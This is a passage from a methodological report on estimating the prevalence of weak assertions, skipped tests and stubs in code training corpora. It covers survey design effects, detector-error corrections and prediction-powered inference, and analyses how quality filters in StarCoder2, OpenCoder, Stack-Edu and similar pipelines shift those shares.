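To calculate the loss, count each test as 1 if it has the pattern and 0 if it doesn't. Let v be the variance of this number, r the correlation between two tests in the same repository, and m the number of tests taken from each repository. The sum over one repository has a variance of m·v from the individual tests, plus r·v for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

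m·v + m(m − 1)·r·v = m·v·[1 + (m − 1)r]

The average over k such repositories, with km tests in all, has variance

k·m·v·[1 + (m − 1)r] / (km)² = (v / km)·[1 + (m − 1)r].

An estimate from km independent tests would have variance v/(km). The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is the design effect, and dividing the number of tests by it gives the effective sample size. Lynn and Gabler trace the design effect formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it in 1965.

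With m = 20 tests per repository and a correlation of r = 0.3 between tests in the same repository, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so 10,000 tests from 500 repositories give about as much information as 1,490 independent tests.

The value 0.3 is an assumption and should be replaced with an estimate from a pilot sample. Kalton and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.05 as typical for many household survey questions. They give much higher values for some questions, such as whether a household has access to a clinic in its village, because everyone in a village has the same answer. The value may also be high for skipped tests, since one `pytestmark` line can skip every test in a file.

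The formula also explains why the popular repositories in the example contribute less information than 200,000 independent tests would. With 100 tests per repository and r = 0.3, the design effect is 30.7, so their 200,000 tests are equivalent to about 6,500 independent ones. The other stratum has 10 tests per repository and a design effect of 3.7, so its 20,000 tests are equivalent to about 5,400. The flagged share across both strata has a standard error of 0.15 percentage points. Treating all the tests as independent would give 0.06.

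Real repositories vary much more in size. For unequal clusters, Kalton and colleagues replace m with Σm²/Σm, an average that gives larger clusters more weight. If 99 repositories have 10 tests each and one has 1,000, the ordinary average is about 20 and the weighted average is 507. Using the weighted average raises the design effect from about 7 to 153, almost entirely because of the one large repository.

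The researcher can prevent this by taking at most 20 tests from any repository. A test's probability of selection is then its repository's probability multiplied by 20 divided by the number of tests in that repository. Alternatively, the researcher can draw repositories in proportion to the size of their test files and take the same number of tests from each, so that all tests have roughly the same chance of selection.

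When a sampling design has both unequal weights and clusters, both increase the variance of its estimates. Kish suggested multiplying the two design effects. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, found that his formula gives a conservative estimate of the actual design effect if it uses a weighted average of the cluster sizes.

Corpus researchers should spread the tests that people label over as many repositories as possible. Household surveys accept clustering because interviewers have to travel, but labeling a corpus requires no travel. The drawback of spreading the tests out is that labelers have to get to know a new project for almost every test.

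### Sample size for a rare pattern

If a share θ of tests have a pattern, an estimate from n independent tests has a standard error of √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Dividing by θ gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − θ) / (nθ))

A relative standard error of 10% requires n = (1 − θ) / (0.01·θ) independent tests, where θ is the share of tests with the pattern. That is 4,900 tests for a pattern found in 2% of tests and 99,900 for one found in 0.1%. Both samples contain about 100 tests with the pattern, and this number determines the relative precision. With 20 tests per repository and a correlation of r = 0.3 between tests in the same repository, the rarer pattern requires about 670,000 tests from 33,500 repositories.

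A detector can process 100,000 tests, but labeling them by hand at one minute each would take one person about 42 working weeks. The researcher therefore has to use the detector's flags for most of the sample and have people label only a small part of it.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let the true share of tests with weak assertions be 2%, and let the detector have a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. In 10,000 tests, the expected counts are:

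| | Weak assertion | No weak assertion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 98 | 258 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,702 | 9,742 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

In the example, the detector flags 258 of 10,000 tests (2.58%), and 160 of those have weak assertions, so its precision is 62%. If only 0.2% of tests had weak assertions, the same detector would flag 16 of the 20 true cases and about 100 other tests, and its precision would fall to 14%. The number of false alarms would barely change because nearly all tests lack the pattern in both cases.

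In general, if R is the recall and S the specificity, the flagged share f is

f = R·θ + (1 − S)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (f + S − 1) / (R + S − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), a paper on medical tests. In the example, the correction gives (0.0258 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 2%, which is the true prevalence.

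The correction is sensitive to errors in specificity. Assuming a specificity of 0.97 gives a numerator of 0.0258 − 0.03 and a corrected estimate of −0.55%. A detector with that specificity would flag about 3% of tests even if none had weak assertions. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for this correction, treats negative estimates as a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Researchers often report zero instead, which hides the problem.

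Smaller errors in specificity are harder to notice. A specificity of 0.985 would give an estimate of 1.4%, and one of 0.995 would give 2.6%. Changing the recall by ten points in either direction only moves the estimate to 1.8% or 2.3%. Dobi and colleagues also found that false positives matter most for rare content. If 0.1% of items break a rule, a labeler with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% gives a measured share nearly twice the true one. Their rule of thumb is to start correcting when the false positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured share. In the example, the false positive rate is almost four tenths of the measured share.

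The correction has three assumptions. Recall and specificity must be the same in the tests used to measure them as in the tests being counted. The detector must do better than chance, since otherwise R + S − 1 is zero or negative. All the figures must refer to the same unit. For instance, Wang and colleagues measured PyNose's accuracy on test classes, so their results can't be used to correct a share of test functions.

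*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when R + S − 1 is small. For a detector with a recall (R) of 0.30 and a specificity (S) of 0.99, the correction multiplies any error in the flagged share by about 3.4.

The variance of the corrected estimate has three parts, as *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) explains for antibody surveys. They come from the main sample, the sample used to measure specificity and the one used to measure recall:

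Var(θ) ≈ [Var(f) + (1 − θ)²·S(1 − S)/n₀ + θ²·R(1 − R)/n₁] / (R + S − 1)²

Here n₀ is the number of labeled tests without the pattern and n₁ the number with it. For a rare pattern, (1 − θ)² is close to 1 and θ² is close to 0, so n₀ matters more. With 1,000 labeled tests that have no weak assertions, uncertainty about the specificity alone adds a standard error of 0.39 percentage points to the 2% estimate.

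### Labels from flagged and unflagged tests

The researcher can skip recall and specificity altogether. People label a random sample of the flagged tests and a random sample of the unflagged ones. If a is the share of flagged tests that really have the pattern and b the share of unflagged tests that do, then

θ = f·a + (1 − f)·b.

In the example, a is 62% and b is 40/9,742, or 0.41%. The flagged tests contribute 1.6 percentage points and the unflagged tests contribute 0.4. The formula assumes that the human labels are correct and that the labeled tests are random samples from their groups. If some tests were more likely to be selected than others, a and b must be weighted shares.

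Estimating the true share requires labeling some unflagged tests too, even though most of the cases are among the flagged ones. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, notes that medical researchers often confirm only positive results, although measuring sensitivity and specificity usually requires confirming negative ones too. In the example, labeling only flagged tests would show that at least 1.6% of tests have weak assertions. If 1% of the unflagged tests had them too, the true share would be 2.6%, but the additional cases could not be estimated from those labels.

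*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a language model judged conversations where AI agents handled transactions for customers, and flagged no defects in one batch. The Rogan-Gladen formula has nothing to correct when the flagged share is zero. The paper concludes that only independent human labels can bound the true rate.

Labeling unflagged tests is useful even when it turns up no weak assertions. If people label 1,000 of them and find none, the true share of unflagged tests with weak assertions is probably below 0.3%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval.

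A second detector is only a partial substitute. The overlap between two detectors' results can indicate how many cases both miss, but only if they miss cases for unrelated reasons. Two syntax-tree detectors, for example, would both miss a weak assertion in a helper function in another file.

### Prediction-powered inference

A third method starts from the detector's answer and subtracts its average error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for cases in which a machine-learning model labels a large dataset and people label a small one. For a share, the estimate is

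θ = (flagged share in the large sample) − (average of flag minus label in the labeled sample).

The detector's flag and the human label are each 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the error, flag minus label, is +1 for a false positive, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct answer. If people label 2,000 randomly chosen tests, they can expect to find about 20 false positives and 8 misses. The average error is then about 12/2,000, or 0.58% using unrounded counts. Subtracting this from the 2.58% of tests that the detector flags gives a corrected rate of 2%.

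The 95% interval is

θ ± 1.96·√(σₑ²/n + σ_f²/N),

where σₑ² is the variance of the errors in the n labeled tests and σ_f² the variance of the flags in the N tests of the large sample. This version assumes independent tests, so for clustered samples the researcher has to replace both terms with variances calculated between repositories.

The method makes no assumption about how accurate the detector is or why it errs. A poor detector produces larger errors and a wider interval, but doesn't bias the estimate. The method requires that the labeled tests be a random sample of the same population and that they weren't used to develop the detector.

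In one application, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated what fraction of galaxies have spiral arms, using image recognition and labels from volunteers. They needed 189 labels to show that the fraction is above 20%, compared with 449 without image recognition.

Survey statisticians had used the same formula since the 1970s under the name "difference estimator". *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the two methods are identical and argues that PPI users could borrow a lot from survey research, including rules for distributing labels among strata. Angelopoulos and colleagues had noted the connection themselves.

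The interval can be wider than one from the labels alone if the detector is poor. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the detector's contribution by a number λ, chosen to minimise the variance:

θ = (average label) + λ·(flagged share in the large sample − flagged share in the labeled sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the detector. If the large sample is much larger than the labeled one, the best λ is the difference between a and b, the shares of true cases among flagged and unflagged tests. In the example, this is 0.62.

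Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels, the tuned version is equivalent in large samples to an estimator based on the shares of true cases among flagged and unflagged items. They also proved that the untuned version is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction whenever the detector makes errors and both use the same randomly sampled labels.

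The correction will be too small if the researcher also uses the labels to improve the detector, for instance by adding a rule for every mistake that people find. The detector will then make fewer mistakes on the labeled tests than on the rest. The simplest solution is to keep one set of labels for improving the detector and another for the estimate. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a method for trained detectors that needs fewer labels. It trains the detector several times, each time leaving out a different part of the labels, and measures the detector's errors on the part left out.

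### Dividing 2,000 labels

The choice of method affects how precise the estimate is for a given number of labels. The next table applies the variance formulas to the example with 2,000 labels. The calculation assumes that each label comes from a different repository and that the researcher has run the detector on enough repositories to make sampling error in the flagged share negligible.

| Method | Tests that people label | Standard error, in percentage points |
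|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 2,000 at random | 0.31 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2,000 at random | 0.32 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 2,000 at random | 0.26 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 2,000 at random | 0.22 |
| Flagged and unflagged groups | 1,000 flagged, 1,000 unflagged | 0.20 |
| Flagged and unflagged groups | 335 flagged, 1,665 unflagged | 0.17 |

Here the Rogan-Gladen correction is slightly worse than not using the detector. For the same precision, the best design needs less than a third of the labels required without the detector, because the number required is proportional to the square of the standard error each design gives with equal numbers of labels.

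Most of the labels in that design go to unflagged tests, even though only one in 240 of them has a weak assertion. Unflagged tests make up 97% of the total, so an error in their estimated share of weak assertions carries over almost in full to the overall estimate, while an error in the share for flagged tests is divided by about 40. The best number of labels for each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels, which is 0.0258 × 0.485 for flagged tests and 0.9742 × 0.064 for unflagged ones. The researcher has to guess these standard deviations or run a small pilot first to estimate them.

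Repositories can be divided further by star count or language. In simulations, *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) found large gains from treating strata separately when the predictions' bias or noise differed between them. When the strata were alike, the stratified method performed about as well as the tuned method without strata.

Published comparisons of these methods mostly cover common outcomes. Chen and colleagues simulated shares between 10% and 90%, with recall and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. They also tested the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbots, where the true share was close to half. The 90% intervals from the tuned method were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. A pattern that occurs in 2% of tests is below the 10% to 90% range they simulated, and a labeled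 sample would contain few true cases, which makes the large-sample formulas less reliable.

### Error rates from other projects

The Rogan-Gladen correction does have the advantage that it can use error rates from an earlier study. A researcher with no budget for labels could apply a detector's published recall and specificity to The Stack. Precision can't be reused this way because it changes with prevalence, even if recall and specificity stay the same.

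A detector's recall and specificity can also differ between published evaluations and The Stack. The evaluations often use popular, well-maintained projects, whereas many repositories in The Stack are student work or abandoned. Projects also use different frameworks, helper functions and naming habits, all of which affect the detector. For example, PyNose has trouble with pytest assertions.

Suppose the specificity of 0.99 in the example was measured on repositories with many stars, and the true specificity for repositories with few stars is 0.985. If the detector flags 1.8% of tests in repositories with few stars, the corrected share is 1.0% using 0.99 but 0.4% using 0.985. Labeling more tests from popular repositories would make the 1.0% estimate look more precise without correcting it.

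*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on a similar assumption. The researchers used 164 pairs of points from scientific reviews to measure how accurately GPT-5.4 recognised when two points were similar, then used the result to correct its answers for larger sets. The correction assumes constant error rates across all 65,704 pairs, which they list as a limitation.

Dobi and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring error rates on a random subsample of the items they are counting. For a corpus, this means labeling some tests from every stratum. If that is too expensive, labeling even 200 tests from unpopular repositories could reveal a large difference in error rates.

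Comparing languages or versions of The Stack requires a separate correction for each one. Mozer shows that a single correction for two groups leaves the estimated difference between them biased if the detector's average error differs between the groups. For example, if a detector overstates the share of weak assertions by 0.6 percentage points in Python and understates it by 0.4 in Java, subtracting the same average error from both leaves the estimated difference wrong by 1 percentage point, however many labels the researcher collects.

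### Confidence intervals

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works poorly for rare patterns. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) cites simulations in which the interval contained the true value less than 85% of the time for shares below 2%. The interval can also extend below zero.

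An interval that ignores the detector's errors can be too narrow. In an antibody survey in Santa Clara County during the COVID-19 pandemic, 50 people, or 1.5% of those tested, were positive. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test* (2020) gives an interval of 1.11% to 1.97% for this raw share. Correcting for the test's errors, including the uncertainty about its accuracy, widened the interval to 0.20% to 3.50%.

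Bayer and colleagues' method handles both low shares and uncertain error rates. It draws thousands of possible values for the flagged share, the recall and the specificity, each from a distribution based on that quantity's exact confidence interval. It puts each set of values into the Rogan-Gladen formula and replaces negative results with zero. The lower limit comes from distributions that push the estimate down, and the upper limit from distributions that push it up. In their simulations, the intervals appeared to contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level, but they were sometimes wider than necessary.

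For clustered samples, the bootstrap is a practical alternative:

1. From each stratum, draw as many repositories as in the original sample, at random and with replacement, so that some repositories occur more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the tests, flags and labels that belong to each drawn repository.
3. Recalculate the weighted estimate, including the correction.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits.

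Drawing whole repositories preserves the similarity between tests in the same repository, so the interval needs no separate adjustment for the design effect. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses a version of this procedure with 82 papers instead of repositories, and also redraws the error rates each time. Its specificity estimate comes from 3 errors in 94 pairs, so the false positive rate could be between roughly 1% and 9%. With that much uncertainty, the correction would be useless for a pattern that occurs in 2% of tests.

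The bootstrap fails if people find no true cases among the unflagged tests, because every repetition then also contains none and the detector's recall is always calculated as perfect. An exact binomial interval for the share of true cases in that group avoids this, and is also safer when there are only a few cases. In the example, people would find about 7 weak assertions among 1,665 unflagged tests. The exact 95% interval for that share is about 0.2% to 0.9%, so missed cases could add 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points to the 1.6 that the flagged tests contribute.

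## How quality filters change the estimate

An estimate for the v3 training set applies to code that has already passed several quality filters. Other developers start from similar repositories but filter them differently, often more strictly, so their training data may contain a larger or smaller share of weak tests. Developers usually report how much code their filters remove, but not how many skipped tests, stubs or weak assertions were in the removed code, so outsiders have to infer the effect on those patterns from the filtering rules.

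### Survival rates and denominators

Let θ be the share of files with a pattern before filtering. The filter keeps a share s₁ of the files with the pattern and a share s₀ of the others. These are the survival rates of the two groups. Of N files, Nθs₁ with the pattern and N(1 − θ)s₀ without it remain, so the new share is

θ′ = θ·s₁ / [θ·s₁ + (1 − θ)·s₀].

Dividing the remaining files with the pattern by those without it gives a simpler form:

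θ′ / (1 − θ′) = [θ / (1 − θ)] · (s₁ / s₀).

A filter multiplies the odds that a file contains the pattern by the survival rate of files with the pattern divided by the survival rate of files without it. For a rare pattern, the odds and the share are almost equal, so the share changes by about the same factor. If a filter keeps 60% of the files with a skipped test and 80% of the others, the ratio is 0.75, and a share of 2% falls to about 1.5%. A filter that keeps 6% and 8% has the same effect on the share.

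A filter that keeps a share K of all files can raise a pattern's share by at most a factor of 1/K, which happens if it keeps every file with the pattern. The share can fall by much more. For example, removing a tenth of all files can raise a share of 2% to at most 2.2%, but it could also lower it to zero.

The formula works for files, test functions or tokens, but the result depends on the denominator, which determines what counts as "the others". In a hypothetical corpus of 10,000 files, 1,000 are test files, and 100 of those are weak. If a filter removes half of the weak test files, half of the other test files and nothing else, the weak share of test files stays at 10%, but the weak share of all files falls from 1% (100 of 10,000) to 0.53% (50 of 9,500).

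### Rules for data files and generated code

The rules that Lozhkov and colleagues applied to v2 target data files and machine-generated code. The v3 pipeline uses the same rules with small adjustments to the lists of languages. None of them mentions tests, but several could remove tests of a particular kind:

| A file goes if | Tests or stubs it could affect |
|---|---|
| its lines average over 100 characters, or one exceeds 1,000 | tests that compare a whole web page or JSON response with a long string |
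| under 25% of its characters are letters | numerical tests with tables of expected values |
| one of the first five lines contains a phrase such as "auto-generated" | tests from a test generator, and server stubs generated from an interface description |
| encoded data fills over half of it, or one stretch exceeds 1,024 characters | tests with an image or certificate pasted in |
| it has over 100,000 lines | hardly any |

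The right-hand column is inference. If it is correct, the rules on line length and letters would raise the share of test files that are weak, because they mostly remove strict tests. An existence check such as `is not None` needs neither a long line nor many digits. The rule on generated code probably lowers the share of stubs.

The filters must have a small effect on Python files as a whole. Lozhkov and colleagues list 56.93 million Python files after near-duplicate removal and 56.19 million in the training data, a loss of 1.3%. If 2% of the files had a skip before filtering, the share afterwards would be between 0.7%, if every removed file had one, and 2.03%, if none did.

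The removed files were large, however, averaging about 56 KB compared with 3.4 KB for the rest, and they held 18% of the bytes. A share measured in bytes could therefore rise by up to 22% in relative terms, while the share of files hardly changed. For Java and JavaScript, the published counts don't isolate the filters' effect, because Lozhkov and colleagues also cut both languages to about 200 GB.

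Other corpora have similar rules. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) gives the same limits for line length and letters.

### Rules that count assertions and placeholders

Huang and colleagues wrote more than 130 filtering rules for the OpenCoder corpus. Several of them affect tests and stubs much more directly:

| A file goes if | Reason given |
|---|---|
| over 40% of its lines contain an `assert` statement | such files are often tests, with simple and repetitive code |
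| over 1% of its lines are placeholders such as `TODO`, `FIXME` or "your code here" | a model might output placeholders instead of code |
| it has more than 0.2 Python functions per line | the functions may be too simple, or the code badly formatted |
| Python cannot parse it | it contains syntax errors |

The assertion rule removes tests that check a lot but keeps files full of empty tests or calls without assertions, because those files have no `assert` lines. Skipped tests still contain their assertions, but the skip markers add lines and so lower the percentage of `assert` lines.

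Suppose the rule removes 270 of the 900 sound test files in the invented corpus and none of the 100 weak ones:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weak test files | 100 | 100 |
| Sound test files | 900 | 630 |
| All files | 10,000 | 9,730 |
| Weak share of test files | 10% | 13.7% |
| Weak share of all files | 1.00% | 1.03% |

The survival ratio is 1 / 0.7, or 1.43, among test files but only 1.03 among all files, because the 270 lost files are a small part of the 9,900 that aren't weak tests. If the placeholder rule then removed 20 of the weak files, the weak share of test files would be 11.3%, still above the starting 10%, while the weak share of all files would be 0.82%, below the starting 1%.

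These numbers are invented. The real effect depends on how many test files exceed 40%, and it probably varies by language. JavaScript tests often use `expect` instead of `assert`, so the rule would miss them unless the developers adapted it.

In a file of fewer than 100 lines, a single `TODO` exceeds the placeholder rule's 1% limit. The rule should therefore remove most fill-in-the-blank programming exercises, and many short files with a stub that the developer marked as unfinished. It also removes short test files with `# TODO: fix` next to a skip marker, but not those in which the skip has no explanation, so a count of skips by stated reason would shift towards "none".

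The limit on functions per line affects short tests as well as stubs, because both pack many functions into few lines. A file with one import and ten two-line tests like `test_median`, each preceded by two blank lines, has ten functions in 41 lines, or 0.24 per line if blank lines count, so the rule removes it. If a developer marks all ten tests as skipped, the markers and the extra import bring the file to 52 lines and 0.19 functions per line, so the rule keeps it.

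The parsing rule removes Python 2 code, including old tests with skip conditions that can no longer change. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) applied a similar rule to about 41 million Python samples from v2. They removed everything that Python 3.10 could not compile, which left 37 million samples, a loss of 9.7%. They did not report what share of the removed files were tests.

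*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes another set of rules, which discard files with less than 30% executable code, Java files that contain only interfaces, and Python files of fewer than 10 tokens. The 30% rule may not affect stubs much, because the paper's definition of executable code includes function bodies, and `pass` is a function body.

The removal of duplicate functions by Zhao and colleagues could change the estimate far more. They compare syntax trees after anonymising names and replacing constants, so all one-argument functions that just return a number count as the same function, as do all methods that contain only `pass`. Keeping one copy of each would remove nearly all such stubs from the corpus. It could also merge `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2` with `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 1`.

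Zhao and colleagues also leave comments out of their code data. This removes commented-out tests and makes skips that were explained in a comment look unexplained.

### Scores from language models

A language model can grade a file as a whole, whereas rules count features of its text. For *Seed-Coder*, ByteDance had DeepSeek-V2-Chat grade 222,066 files from 0 to 10 and trained a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict the grades. ByteDance then removed roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of all files.

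The grading prompt covers readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. It specifies a score of zero for files with "little to none effective logic", which fits a file containing only stubs. One stub among twenty working functions would probably make little difference to the score. The prompt also penalizes large commented-out blocks, so tests that developers disabled by commenting them out should be rarer after filtering.

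The prompt doesn't mention skip markers. It discourages calling the same function many times and embedding a lot of hard-coded data, which could count against thorough tests. A strict test of `median` with thirty lists and thirty expected values does both, while a smoke test with a single call does neither. The grader may still recognise a good test, so it is uncertain whether the filter raises or lowers the share of weak assertions.

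The smaller model's grades were off by 0.91 points on average across 1,178 test files, but ByteDance notes that files deserving a zero, the grade that matters most for filtering out stubs, remained hard to identify. Some stub files that DeepSeek-V2-Chat would have rejected therefore stayed in the corpus.

A second family of filters, which goes back to *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), selects for educational value. The paper used GPT-4 to judge about 100,000 samples from The Stack's Python files and Stack Overflow by their value to a student learning basic coding concepts, then trained a classifier on those judgments to score the rest of the data.

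*SmolLM2* (2025) introduces Stack-Edu, a similarly filtered version of the v2 training data. Llama3-70B-Instruct rated files from 0 to 5, and separate classifiers for each of 15 languages were trained on its ratings. In the Python prompt, a file gets its third point if it introduces key programming concepts and has a clear structure and some comments. The fourth point is for self-contained code similar to a school exercise or a tutorial. Stack-Edu keeps files that score at least 3, or at least 2 for Java.

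Most test files would probably score low on this scale, because they import the code they test, so they aren't self-contained, and they seldom introduce a concept. If so, filtering would sharply reduce the share of all files that contain a weak test, regardless of how common weak tests are among the remaining test files. Those files may include a larger share of testing tutorials, in which skip markers are demonstrations. Stubs could become more common, because a school exercise with an empty function body is close to the prompt's description of a four-point file.

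Quality filters could have a large effect on comparisons between languages. Stack-Edu keeps 42.1 of 45.6 billion Java tokens (92%), 21.8 of 50.6 billion Python tokens (43%) and 11.1 of 45.3 billion JavaScript tokens (25%). If test-weakening patterns are more common in one of these languages than another in Stack-Edu, the difference could come entirely from the filter. The developers chose the Java threshold because it improved benchmark results, but the benchmarks consist of short programming problems, so their results are weak evidence of whether a filter keeps good tests.

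"Filtered with Stack-Edu" can also refer to different filters. *IMU-1* (2026) describes training a small model on Python files that score above 3.75, and later on files above 4.1. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports sampling from the top 20% of quality groups in each language, with different weights. When a developer repeats some files and samples others only partly, each survival rate in the formula becomes the average number of times a file of that kind appears in training, which can exceed 1.

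### Star thresholds and connected repositories

Some filters remove whole repositories. *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus for language models, leaves out GitHub repositories with few or no stars, along with files that have too few or too many comments.

A star threshold has the same effect as dropping a stratum. In the sampling example, the detector flagged 1.8% of tests in repositories with few stars and 4.14% in those with many, or 2.58% overall. Removing the less popular repositories would raise the flagged share to 4.14%, even though developers' testing habits hadn't changed. In reality, popular projects could just as well have the lower share, and anyone can check this using the star counts in v3. If popular projects have more tests per file of ordinary code, a threshold would raise the share of all files that contain a weak test, even if the share of tests that are weak is the same in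 both groups.

Filtering code by repository stars can make a model worse. Huang and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on all their code and one only on code from repositories with at least five stars. The second had a lower training loss but did worse on benchmarks. They attribute this to lost diversity and advise against the filter, so a developer who follows their advice keeps the tests of unpopular projects.

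*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a newer criterion for code used in midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. The criterion keeps a repository if at least 20% of its code files import another file in the same repository.

This rule probably favours projects that have tests, although it doesn't mention them either. A repository with eight independent scripts and two test files that each import one of the scripts would just qualify, because two of its ten files import another. Without the tests it would score zero. The rule should therefore raise the share of test files in the corpus, and with it the share of all files that contain a weak test.

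The same recipe excludes the repositories behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks, so that models can't memorise the answers. These are established projects with extensive tests, such as Django. There are too few of them to affect a count of repositories, but excluding them may slightly change a count of test functions. The recipe also drops Python 2 code and raises Python's weight in the mixture from 23.5% to 31%, which changes any share calculated across languages.

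### Rewritten code

Fujii and colleagues filtered Python code and then had a language model rewrite it. They ran pylint, a program that checks code for errors and poor style, on the files that compiled. Dropping files that scored below 7 out of 10 reduced the dataset from 36.7 million samples to 24.1 million.

Pylint's default formula deducts ten points divided by the number of statements for each ordinary warning. A file containing only the stub version of `median` has two statements and one warning, for the unused argument, so it scores 5 and is removed. A skip marker causes no warning. Fujii and colleagues also switched off the warning for `TODO` comments, so marking a stub with `TODO` does not lower its score, unlike in OpenCoder. They multiplied each score by one minus the share of comments, which makes it hard for a file with many commented-out tests to reach 7.

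Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then rewrote the remaining files twice. The first rewrite improved names, comments and formatting. The prompt for the second was meant to make each file self-contained and efficient, and to turn "too simple" code into something more educational. The resulting corpus, SwallowCode, has 16.1 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* describes reusing the method to produce another 18.8 billion.

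A survival rate can't capture the effect of rewriting files with a model, because a file may stay in the corpus but lose the pattern. A model asked to make a stub more useful might write the missing function. A test file that imports `median` from elsewhere isn't self-contained, so the model might add its own version of `median` and either keep or drop the test. It could also introduce a weak assertion that no human wrote.

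Let k be the share of files with the pattern that still have it after rewriting, and c the share of other files that gain it. If rewriting removes no files,

θ′ = θ·k + (1 − θ)·c.

With θ = 2%, k = 20% and c = 0.5%, the new share is 0.4% + 0.49% = 0.89%, less than half the original. Most of the remaining cases come from the rewriting model, which matters for the conjecture that models learn test weakening from human programmers, because humans did not write those cases. The values of k and c are guesses, and there are no published figures to replace them.

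There is some evidence that rewriting disturbs the link between tests and code. After the first rewrite, models trained on the data scored about 10 points lower on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. Fujii and colleagues traced the drop to function names. The rewritten data followed Python's naming conventions, and so did the models trained on it, but the benchmark's tests called functions by their original, unconventional names. The same renaming could break real tests in the corpus or cause errors in a detector that finds test functions by name.

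### Limits from published totals

The published totals do not show how filters affect skipped tests, but they give the largest possible rise, 1/K, in a pattern's share of all files, bytes or tokens in a language:

| Filter | Unit | Kept (measured) | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 rules, Python | files | 98.7% | 1.01 times |
| StarCoder2 rules, Python | bytes | 82% | 1.22 times |
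| Seed-Coder scores | files | about 90% | 1.11 times |
| Python 3.10 syntax check | files | 90.3% | 1.11 times |
| pylint score of 7 or more | files | 65.7% | 1.52 times |
| Stack-Edu, Java | tokens | 92% | 1.08 times |
| Stack-Edu, Python | tokens | 43% | 2.3 times |
| Stack-Edu, JavaScript | tokens | 25% | 4.1 times |

These limits do not apply to shares of test files or test functions, because none of the totals counts tests separately. A filter that keeps 99% of all files could still remove half of the test files.

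### A before-and-after study of v3

A researcher can measure the survival rates directly from the full corpus and the training set of v3. Comparing the two as they stand would be misleading, though, because the training set has also had near-duplicates removed.

A study of Python could proceed as follows:

1. Run a syntax-tree detector on every distinct Python file in the full corpus, and record the flags, the number of test functions and the size of each file.
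2. In each near-duplicate cluster, select the file that the pipeline should have kept, using the published order of stars, forks, licence and age. Files without near-duplicates count as clusters of one.
3. Apply the published quality rules to the selected files and note every rule that each file breaks.
4. Check which of the selected files are in the training set.
5. Have people label samples of flagged and unflagged files, both among those that the filters removed and among those that they kept.

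The change between steps 1 and 2 is the effect of near-duplicate removal, and the change between steps 2 and 4 is mainly the effect of filtering. Suppose that 2.4% of files have a skip in the full corpus, 1.8% after the pipeline keeps one file per cluster, and 1.9% in the training set. Then near-duplicate removal caused the whole decline, and the filters raised the share slightly. Anyone who compared only the first and last figures would wrongly attribute the decline to the quality filters.

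Matching files by repository and path is safer than matching them by content, because placeholders replace personal data in some training files. The detector should also run on the original text at every stage. A placeholder such as `<NAME>` outside a string is a syntax error in Python, so redaction alone could make some tests undetectable.

Step 3 separates the effects of the individual rules. Many files break several rules, so counting every file that breaks a given rule overstates that rule's effect. When Huang and colleagues set their thresholds, they looked at the files that only the rule in question removed, and the same comparison works here. Files that break no rule but are still missing from the training set point to other causes, such as the reduced sampling of very large repositories.

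A researcher who can't process the whole corpus should follow one sample of files through the filters instead of drawing separate samples before and after. Suppose the filters keep 97% of files with a skip and 98.7% of the others, and 2% of files have a skip at the start. The share then falls from 2% to 1.966%. Detecting so small a difference with two separate samples would take about 1.4 million files in each. A single sample of 100,000 files would contain about 2,000 with a skip, and their survival rate would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, small enough to tell 97% from 98.7%. (Both calculations assume independent files, so clustering by repository would increase the numbers.)

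Step 5 includes removed files because generated and badly formatted code may cause more false alarms than ordinary code. If it does, filtering it out lowers the flagged share even though the true share stays the same.

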